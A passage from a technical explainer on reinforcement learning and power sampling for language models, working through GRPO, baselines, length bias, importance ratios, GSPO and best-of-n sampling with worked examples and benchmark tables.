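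Squaring the sample probabilities gives 0.16 for the sample that begins with *a* and 0.04 for each of the others, so the probability of *a* rises from 40 per cent to 0.16/0.28, or 57 per cent. Squaring the token probabilities instead gives 0.16 for *a* and 0.36 for *b*, so the probability of *a* falls to 0.16/0.52, or 31 per cent.

| Sample | Score | Reference model | Penalised optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Squared samples | Squared tokens |
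|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and its continuation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| b, first continuation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| b, second continuation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| b, third continuation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

At low temperature, the probability of a sample is its original probability to the power $\alpha$, divided by the product of the normalising sums at each token. These sums differ between samples. In the example, the sum at the second token is 1 after a but only 1/3 after b, where the probability is spread over three tokens. Dividing by 1/3 triples the weight of the samples that begin with b. The power distribution has no such correction, so it favours a token with a few very likely continuations over one with many less likely ones, as Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

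*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that each next-token probability in the power distribution is proportional to the token's low-temperature weight times a factor for the possible continuations. This is the formula for $\pi^*(v \mid s)$ above with log-probability as the score. At the last token no continuations remain, so power sampling and low-temperature sampling give the same probabilities.

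Earlier in the text, the two distributions can disagree almost completely. *Reasoning with Sampling* by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), a later paper that shares Karan and Du's main title, notes that they can be arbitrarily far apart with only two tokens. Suppose token *a* has probability 0.1 and one continuation, and token *b* has probability 0.9 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. Squaring token probabilities gives *a* a probability of about 1 per cent, whereas squaring sample probabilities gives it about 99 per cent. If the 10,000 continuations are different wordings of one good answer, the power distribution almost eliminates that answer because its probability is split among so many wordings.

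### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or mainly concentrates its output on samples that were already likely, which is called sharpening. If sharpening is enough, drawing from the power distribution of an untuned model should bring similar gains without training or an outside score.

Exact sampling is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two samples' probabilities. The model writes a draft. The program then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on. The program keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$, corrected for how likely the model is to propose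 each version. Karan and Du extended the text in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted rewrites per block and $\alpha = 4$.

They compared the results with those of models tuned on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks).

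| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

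With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it at programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling led by 60 points at programming, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming, so the lead is not good evidence for power sampling.

Low temperature accounts for much of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues ran the same sampler on five models and averaged over eight runs. On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone produced 79 to 90 per cent of the sampler's gain with four of the models, and 39 per cent with Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, the sampler scored about a point higher than low temperature with one model and slightly lower with the other four.

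The programming results also depend on the test set-up. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B solved 33 per cent of HumanEval in Karan and Du's experiments but 64 per cent in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026). Karan and Du's sampler improved on ordinary sampling by 29 percentage points in their own experiments and by 12 in *Power-SMC*.

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. This takes roughly as much compute per problem as generation does in one pass of GRPO training. But training happens once, while power sampling needs the extra compute for every answer. The rewrites must also happen one after another, so the slowdown is greater than the increase in tokens. Azizi and colleagues found that power sampling took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling.

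Two faster methods aim at the same distribution. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor for future continuations by generating eight continuations of each of eight candidate tokens. In one case this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original sampler. Azizi and colleagues generate 64 candidates in parallel at low temperature and weight each one to restore the missing normalising sums. From time to time they copy the candidates with high weights and drop those with low weights. On their hardware this took between 0.8 and 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, and accuracy at least matched the original sampler's in most of their tests.

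Together, these results make it plausible that much of what GRPO achieved in these experiments was sharpening. They don't show that reinforcement learning always works this way, because the models are small and the two methods use different scores. Reinforcement learning with checked answers favours correct samples, while power sampling favours probable ones. In the two-token example, the outside score made b more likely, while squaring the sample probabilities made a more likely. Power sampling improves accuracy only where a model's more probable samples are also more often correct.

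### Sharper distributions and worse answers

Even where probable samples are usually right, the common method of drawing several solutions and taking a majority vote on the final answer may be a better use of compute than drawing a single sample. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Ji and colleagues found that a vote among 16 ordinary samples was right 78.9 per cent of the time, ahead of their power sampler at 75.8 per cent and about level with GRPO at 78.5 per cent.

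Power sampling can make voting choose the wrong answer, because it shifts probability towards the most probable single sample, even when several less probable samples together make another answer more likely. Suppose that in the two-token example a leads to a wrong answer and the three samples that begin with b all reach the right one. The right answer gets 60% of the vote under the reference model, but only 43% under the squared distribution and 16% at $\alpha = 4$.

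In August 2026, Yang, Sun and Ma reported this effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, after testing three models on three benchmarks. For each problem they drew eight ordinary samples and took a consensus, first with equal weights and then with the weights that the power distribution implies at $\alpha = 4$. The power weights lowered the score in seven of the nine cases. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, for a model with four billion parameters on olympiad mathematics. Taking the first of the eight samples would have scored 21.5 per cent.

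In the case they analyse most closely, the power weights raised the average share of weight on correct samples from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer's average lead over the most heavily weighted wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. If both figures are means, that wrong answer held about half of all the weight on wrong answers before sharpening and practically all of it afterwards. This concentration suggests that the weights had nearly collapsed onto one sample per problem. Such a collapse can easily happen because, at $\alpha = 4$, a sample whose log-probability is three nats higher than another's gets about 8,100 times its weight, and long solutions can easily differ by more than three nats.

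This makes the 18.5-point figure somewhat hard to interpret. Reweighting eight ordinary samples leaves perhaps one effective vote, while eight fresh samples from the power distribution would give eight. The researchers did find that a weighted vote and repeated sampling chose the same answer to 99.55 per cent of 1,118 questions. But in that test they weighted candidates from a power sampler, and both methods were right on 91 per cent of the questions. The 18.5-point figure is good evidence that a sharpened distribution can make a vote less accurate, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a deployed power sampler would lose.

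A fixed exponent also changes the model's distribution far more on some problems than on others. For $\alpha$ close to 1, the KL divergence from the original model is about $(\alpha - 1)^2/2$ times the variance of the samples' log-probabilities. The distribution therefore changes little on a problem whose samples have similar probabilities, and much more when the probabilities are widely spread. The same approximation holds for the penalised optimum of any score, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha - 1$ and the variance of the score in place of that of the log-probability. The same $\beta$ can therefore move the model different distances from the reference model on different prompts.

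When the researchers replaced raw log-probabilities with ranks within each problem and capped the advantage of the highest ranks, the consensus improved in five of the nine cases and never fell by more than about a point.

Power sampling has had problems with stronger models, even for single answers. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found that it did worse than ordinary sampling on most of their tests with Qwen3.5-9B. They attribute part of the problem to the original sampling program, in which a rewrite that ended early shortened the draft and later rewrites could not lengthen it again.

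They fixed this and ran several copies of the sampler with different exponents. The low-exponent copies explored, and the program sometimes swapped their drafts with those of the high-exponent copies. This version beat or matched GRPO in every comparison with two Qwen3 models. It also beat a single copy given the same number of tokens, for example by 58.4 to 54.9 per cent on programming problems. Since all the versions aim at the power distribution, some of the earlier shortfall came from a fault in the search. The lost votes have a different cause, since even a perfect sampler would favour the single most probable route.

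### Planning and next-token training

Karan and Du, and also Zhou and colleagues, describe power sampling as biased towards planning. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that must add 2 and 2. The model starts to plan with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. It answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when it plans and 55 per cent of the time when it guesses. At $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling cuts the share of planned solutions to 16.5 per cent, while the power distribution raises it to 55 per cent.

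This result depends on how many ways the calculation can be worded, though. In the toy model, a plan leads to only one calculation. If the model could write that calculation in three equally likely ways, samples from the power distribution would start with a plan only about 4 per cent of the time. The power distribution favours beginnings whose probability is concentrated on a few continuations, and these are good plans in only some problems.

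A model that predicts one token at a time can express any amount of lookahead, because any distribution over finished samples, including the penalised optimum, has an equivalent set of next-token probabilities. The probability of a token after a given beginning is the total probability of the samples that continue with that token, divided by the total for all samples with that beginning. In the two-token example, this gives b its probability of 0.82. The stronger claim that only training on whole samples can produce planning, on the grounds that the token-level loss judges one token at a time, is therefore mathematically wrong.

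Next-token training can also teach those probabilities. Suppose a developer draws samples from the reference model, keeps those the imaginary judge approves, and fine-tunes on them with cross-entropy. Of the approved samples, 82 per cent begin with b, so the loss at the first position is lowest when the model gives b a probability of 0.82. The loss there compares a prediction with one token, but that token comes from a text the judge selected for its ending.

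People writing ordinary text also choose early words with later ones in mind. To predict whether the next word is "a" or "an", a model has to estimate accurately how likely the word after it is to begin with a vowel sound. To predict the next token well in a carefully constructed argument, it would need to anticipate much more.

The practical difficulty is that a network of limited size must compute the factor $V$, which averages over every possible continuation. Ji and colleagues' sampler estimates $V$ by writing out 64 partial continuations at each step, whereas a trained network must produce its probabilities in one pass. Networks trained on whole-sample scores have the same limit, but their training differs from token-level fine-tuning in the evidence it supplies. The score identifies good endings even if no demonstration contains them, and the samples show which endings the current model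 can reach.

Higher probabilities for good first tokens don't prove that the network represents what comes later. In the two-token example, repeated reward for samples that begin with b could teach the model to start with b without representing the second token. A network that works out the second token in advance could give the same probabilities. To tell which is happening, researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal activity as it generates text.

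## Turning one score into an update for every token

The gradient of the expected score is a sum over every possible sample, which is far too long to compute. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues built on, estimates it from a few samples that the model has drawn. It uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

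$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The log-probability of a sample is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The training program draws a sample, obtains its score and computes the quantity in brackets. The sum over tokens is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning would update the model if the sample were a demonstration. REINFORCE therefore fine-tunes the model on its own output, and the size and sign of each step depend on the score.

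Every token in the sample gets the same multiplier, $r$. If an 800-token solution drops a minus sign at token 650 and scores −1, the update lowers the probability of all 800 tokens, including the 649 correct ones before the error. Working out which tokens led to the score is called credit assignment, and REINFORCE relies on averaging over many samples to do this.

The averaging does work, given enough samples. A network first computes a raw number for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Averaged over samples, REINFORCE pushes the logit of token $v$ by

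$$\pi(v)\,\big(\bar r(v) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r(v)$ is the average score of samples that continue with $v$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all continuations. In the two-token example of the previous section, the model starts with b 60 per cent of the time, a third of those samples score 1, and everything else scores 0. The overall average is 0.2, so the push on b is $0.6 \times (0.33 - 0.2) = 0.08$, and the push on a is −0.08. The first token gets the right credit although nobody scored it.

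### Subtracting a baseline

A few samples can give a very poor estimate of this average. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a reward model scores "yes" at 11 and "no" at 10. A sampled "yes" pushes the logit of "yes" by $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and a sampled "no" pushes it by $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The average push is 0.25, in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 5.25. It would take 441 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the average push.

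Subtracting 10.5 from both scores removes the problem. The push is now $0.5 \times 0.5$ for "yes" and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$ for "no", which is 0.25 either way. The number subtracted is called a baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the advantage.

The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the proof token by token. Let $B$ be any number that depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens but not on the token about to be drawn. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

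$$B \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = B\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) = B\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing every token up by the same amount has no effect on average. Subtracting a good baseline from the score therefore makes the estimated update less noisy without changing the policy that training aims for.

### A value for each unfinished sample

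The baseline may depend on the earlier tokens, so it can differ from position to position. PPO gets such a baseline from a value model, which estimates the final score from the unfinished sample. A token's advantage can then be the estimate just after it minus the estimate just before it.

In the two-token example, the value is 0.2 before the first token, 0.33 after b and 0 after a. Once the sample is complete, its score replaces the estimated value. The table compares the advantages computed from these values with those from a single baseline of 0.2.

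| Sample | Single baseline: first token | Single baseline: second token | Value model: first token | Value model: second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, successful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| b, unsuccessful | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| a | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

With the value model, b gets the same credit whether or not the sample succeeds, because starting with b was a good choice either way. With the single baseline, b's credit also averages 0.13 over the three samples, but in each sample it is either 0.80 or −0.20.

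These numbers assume a perfect value model. A real one makes errors, which distort the credit each token gets. PPO usually limits their effect with generalised advantage estimation, which blends differences between successive values with the final score minus the value before the token. The differences between values are less noisy, but using the final score reduces reliance on the value model.

Training a value model also takes a lot of compute. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team leave value models out because the team had found no general and scalable way to make them reliable. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead seek denser feedback by having a language model judge how much each step contributed.

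### GRPO with four samples

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the value model with a comparison between samples. The model writes $G$ samples for the same prompt, and every token of sample $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four solutions to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the correct solution an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = 1.73$ and each wrong one an advantage of $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct solution and lowers the probability of every token in the others, regardless of how much each token contributed to the score.

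Strictly, the group mean is not a valid baseline, because it includes the sample's own score. The error is harmless because it only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor. With four samples, subtracting the mean of all four gives exactly three quarters of what subtracting the mean of the other three would give.

If all four solutions are wrong, or all are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removes such prompts during training. Liu and colleagues checked in advance whether untuned models solved mathematics problems at least once in eight attempts, because training can't reinforce correct solutions that a model never produces.

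GRPO also uses only the scores of the samples in a group. *LamPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each sample with each of the others and gives a comparison more weight when the sample is the more probable of the two. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, it averaged 53.6 per cent over four tests, compared with 51.4 for GRPO. Part of the gain came from an extra reward for overlap with reference solutions. Without that reward, LamPO scored 89.2 per cent on MATH500, about the same as GRPO's 89.3. The weighting may also have a drawback, because it gives little credit to correct solutions that the model considers improbable, although the model has the most to learn from them.

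### Length and difficulty

GRPO averages over the tokens of each sample before it averages over samples, which divides each token's advantage by the length of its sample. In the example above, this gives −0.0058 per token for a wrong solution of 100 tokens and −0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Long wrong solutions therefore lose less probability than short ones. Among correct solutions, GRPO favours short ones.

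Liu and colleagues pointed this out because dividing by length could partly explain why DeepSeek's model R1-Zero wrote longer and longer solutions as it trained. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The researchers found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because all sequences have the same length.

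Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems with each method. Solutions grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, solutions kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, whose wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter. The bias therefore explains only some of the growth. Accuracy was about the same with both methods.

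*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links longer outputs to training on wrong answers. A fine-tuning method that learned from both right and wrong samples produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from right ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much the model learns from each prompt. If a fraction $p$ of samples succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. The division therefore gives the second prompt five times the weight of the first. For large groups, the expected gradient becomes $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO then maximises the average of this function over prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 per cent increases the new objective about four times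 as much as raising one from 50 to 51 per cent.

A developer may well want GRPO's emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts, though Liu and colleagues call it a bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates taken from a real set of mathematics problems. Prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent accounted for 17 per cent of GRPO's total gradient, and by the end of training the hardest quarter of prompts had reached a mean success rate of 99 per cent. A real network would probably do less well, because the simulation gives each prompt its own parameter, so learning one prompt can't disturb another. GRPO's division by length is harder to defend, because it encourages longer wrong answers, which few developers want.

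### Samples from an older policy

The REINFORCE formula requires samples from the current policy, but the samples are often slightly out of date. Generating long solutions is slow, so developers generate a large batch, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. By the last small batch, the model has been updated several times since it generated the samples. Zheng and colleagues call this mismatch staleness.

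A less obvious mismatch also arises because developers usually generate samples with one program and compute gradients with another, each built for speed at its job. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters.

There is an exact correction for both. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the samples. Then

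$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio of the whole sample. It gives more weight to samples that the current policy would produce more often than $\mu$ did. The ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, which makes it almost useless for long samples. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and this one sample outweighs the rest of the batch. If each has a ratio of 0.99, the product is 0.00004 and the sample has practically no effect.

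PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token. They also limit how far one batch can move the policy, by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of token $t$ and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more probable than it was when the model generated it, its gradient drops to zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20 per cent less probable.

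The ratio of one token corrects for the choice of that token. It ignores that the current policy might rarely have reached that point in the text, or might continue differently afterwards. Zheng and colleagues explain why the method can work anyway. They write each token's ratio as $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$ and multiply out:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t} \delta_t + \text{products of two or more } \delta\text{s}.$$

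If the $\delta$s are small enough, the products hardly matter. The ratio of the whole sample is then about $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, which differs from the sum of the token ratios, $\sum_t \rho_t$, only by a constant. Constants have no gradient, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right] \approx \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t} \rho_t\, r(x,y)\right].$$

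The right-hand side is REINFORCE with a ratio on each token. It is a first-order approximation to the exact gradient.

How small the $\delta$s need to be depends on the length of the sample. For 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the approximation gives $1 + 1000 \times 0.01 = 11$, but the true product is about 21,000. At 0.99 it gives −9, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. At 1.0001 it gives 1.100, close to the true product of 1.105. The error is usually smaller in real samples, because some tokens have become more probable and others less. With 500 ratios of 1.01 and 500 of 0.99, the approximation gives 1 and the true product is 0.95.

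### Experiments on a mixture-of-experts model

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. In this kind of model, a small router selects a few groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. Such models are especially prone to mismatch because a tiny rounding difference or a single update can make the router select different experts, and the token's probability then changes abruptly.

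The researchers trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems with checked answers, using 1,024 samples per step and up to 32,768 tokens per sample. The basic algorithm was REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline, a ratio on each token, and clipping. They deliberately generated samples at lower numerical precision than they used in training, which widens the gap between the generation and training programs. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

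The first experiments used one update per batch, so the samples were never stale and the ratio corrected only for rounding. The basic algorithm did best. Without the ratio, training soon collapsed, and the variety of the model's token choices fell sharply. With GRPO's division by length added, training stayed stable but test scores were lower, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' argument against it.

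They then split each batch into two, four or eight updates. Training now also needed clipping and routing replay, which records the experts selected for each token and forces the same selection during the update. Training collapsed early if either was missing. With two updates per batch, it worked better to replay the experts that the training program had selected. With four or eight, training stayed stable only when they replayed the experts that the generating program had selected. The drawback of replay is that the model trains with experts it would not always select itself, and with one update per batch replay brought no gain.

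The results fit the theory well, since every change that made the approximation worse also made training worse. However, the theory doesn't predict how large the mismatch can get before training fails. The runs also covered only one kind of task, at a precision chosen to make training difficult. Zheng and colleagues note that an earlier team had found replay useful even without stale samples, in shorter runs at higher precision. Once training was stable, the runs reached similar peak scores however many updates they made per batch.

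### One ratio for the whole sample

The Qwen team had proposed another solution in July 2025, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). It takes the ratio of the whole sample and removes the explosive growth with a root:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}.$$

GSPO's ratio $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a sample of 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01 has $s = 1.01$. GSPO gives every token in the sample this weight and clips whole samples instead of single tokens, so the correction applies to the whole sample, as the score does. But $s$ is a root of the full ratio, which is the product of the token ratios, so it is no longer the exact correction. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the choice between these ratios as one between bias and variance. Only the full ratio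 is unbiased, but it has higher variance than the token ratio or GSPO's ratio.

The paper proposes a cumulative ratio, the product of the ratios up to the current token, which corrects for how likely the current policy is to reach that point. It describes the cumulative ratio as unbiased and less erratic than the full ratio. When the score is for the finished sample, the cumulative ratio can be unbiased only if each token's advantage is taken as given, because the older policy still generated the rest of the text.

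| Correction | Weight on each token | 1,000 ratios of 1.01 | 500 of 1.01, then 500 of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | Its own ratio | 1.01 | 1.01, then 0.99 |
| Full ratio | Product of all ratios | 21,000 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative ratio | Product up to that token | Rises to 21,000 | Rises to 145, falls to 0.95 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean of all ratios | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Several papers from 2026 modify GSPO. *HISPO* (2026) writes out GSPO's gradient, which contains the same division by length as GRPO's, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a version meant to remove the resulting bias. *HISPO* divides the sample into segments, because GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) mixes token and sequence ratios, on the grounds that GSPO blurs credit within the sample and often needs tight clipping, which slows learning.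 *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, builds on GSPO and describes a variant that allows a different advantage for each token and gives the same result as GSPO when all the advantages in a sample are equal.

Lin and colleagues keep GSPO's ratio but average over all the tokens in a group, which avoids dividing by each sample's length. They also penalise certain abrupt changes. The table gives plain averages of their scores on seven mathematics tests (the averages in the paper are about two points lower). The GPG method uses no importance ratio.

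| Model | GRPO | GPG | GSPO | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 46.3 |

GSPO beats GRPO by less than a point, and GPG does about as well as GSPO, so the choice of ratio mattered little in this set-up. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result from training a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with and without GSPO's weights. The learning curves mostly overlap, and the paper attributes GSPO's success to its clipping. The overlap makes sense because the geometric mean stays so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little. This result is compatible with the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw, since they removed token ratios that were correcting for a large difference in precision.

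The sequence ratio matters more for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The probability of each token given the ones before it is hard to compute for these models, so the token ratio has no clear meaning. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, estimate the probability of the whole sample instead. The raw ratio was extremely large or small, and training worked only after they divided its logarithm by the sample's length, as GSPO does. On Sudoku puzzles, a version with token ratios improved at first and then collapsed, while the sequence version kept improving. The sequence version raised one model's average score from 15.7 to 86.0 per cent, compared with 22 and 23 per cent for two earlier methods.

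### The dispute over translation

All these methods assume that the score drives the improvement. Machine translation researchers questioned this early on. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described reinforcement learning as effective but unstable. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used REINFORCE to tune a German–English system for higher BLEU, which rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose almost as much, to 30.72.

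A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but it can still change a model. If a token has a probability of 0.9, the program draws it nine times in ten and pushes its logit up by 0.1 each time. One time in ten, it draws another token and pushes the first token's logit down by 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but if training visits each context only a few times, most contexts get only the small increases, and the likely tokens become more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and they suspected that it explained much of the gain in BLEU. In the run with the real reward, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

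They also simulated choosing a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

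The push on a token's logit is the token's probability multiplied by its score minus the average score, $p \times (\text{score} - \text{average})$. Suppose that a mediocre token has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 1, the best token has a probability of 0.01 and a score of 2, and the rest score 0. The average score is then 0.92, so the mediocre token gets a push of $0.9 \times 0.08 = 0.072$ and the best one gets $0.01 \times 1.08 = 0.011$. At first, the mediocre token's logit rises nearly seven times as fast as the best token's.

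Choshen and colleagues also criticised minimum risk training, the method of Shen and colleagues, because it rescales probabilities within a small set of samples and so doesn't maximise the expected score. They prove this with an example in which the best parameter value is 0.25 but the method settles near 0.295. In that example, the error lowers the expected score only from 0.563 to 0.560.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied to these criticisms in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The dispute is about whether the score matters at all and, separately, whether tuning can promote outputs that the model rarely produces.

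On the first point, the defenders of reinforcement learning have the better case. The main models of Ranzato and colleagues did best on whichever metric they had trained on, which a general sharpening of probabilities would not produce. When OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward, its model's output changed completely. The constant-reward effect also depends on having no baseline. Choshen and colleagues themselves found that subtracting a baseline stopped their translation system from learning. In GRPO, equal scores give advantages of zero, so a constant reward has no effect.

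Their second doubt has held up better. A baseline doesn't change the expected update, so rare outputs still gain probability slowly, however good they are. Karan and Du's sampler, which only sharpens the untuned model's distribution, nearly matched GRPO in mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that some large gains from reinforcement learning mostly restore an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 per cent on five mathematics tests when given only the questions, but 7.9 per cent when the questions were in R1-Zero's prompt format. Reinforcement learning with that format raised the score to about 40 per cent, but about 25 of the 32 points gained only made up for the unfamiliar format.

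The model's earlier training matters for the same reason. A small Llama model with little mathematical training barely improved when Liu and colleagues tuned it with Dr. GRPO. After further pretraining on mathematical text, the model gained much more from the same tuning.

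## Selecting and copying high-scoring samples

A policy gradient reinforces good samples that the model already sometimes produces. A program can also select those samples and either return the best one to the user, leaving the model unchanged, or fine-tune the model on the best ones with the ordinary token-level loss.

### Best of n

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of $n$ samples from the reference model. To find the distribution of its output, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, so that a sample at the 99th percentile has $F = 0.99$. The best of $n$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, subtract the probability that all $n$ score strictly lower, which leaves the probability of returning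 $y$. If no two samples tie and each has a tiny probability, as long texts do, the result is very close to

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

With $n = 16$, a sample at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely, while a median sample keeps 0.05 per cent of its probability. No sample can become more than $n$ times as likely.

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $\log(nF^{n-1})$ over the returned samples. Among these, the average of $\log F$ is $-1/n$, which gives

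$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

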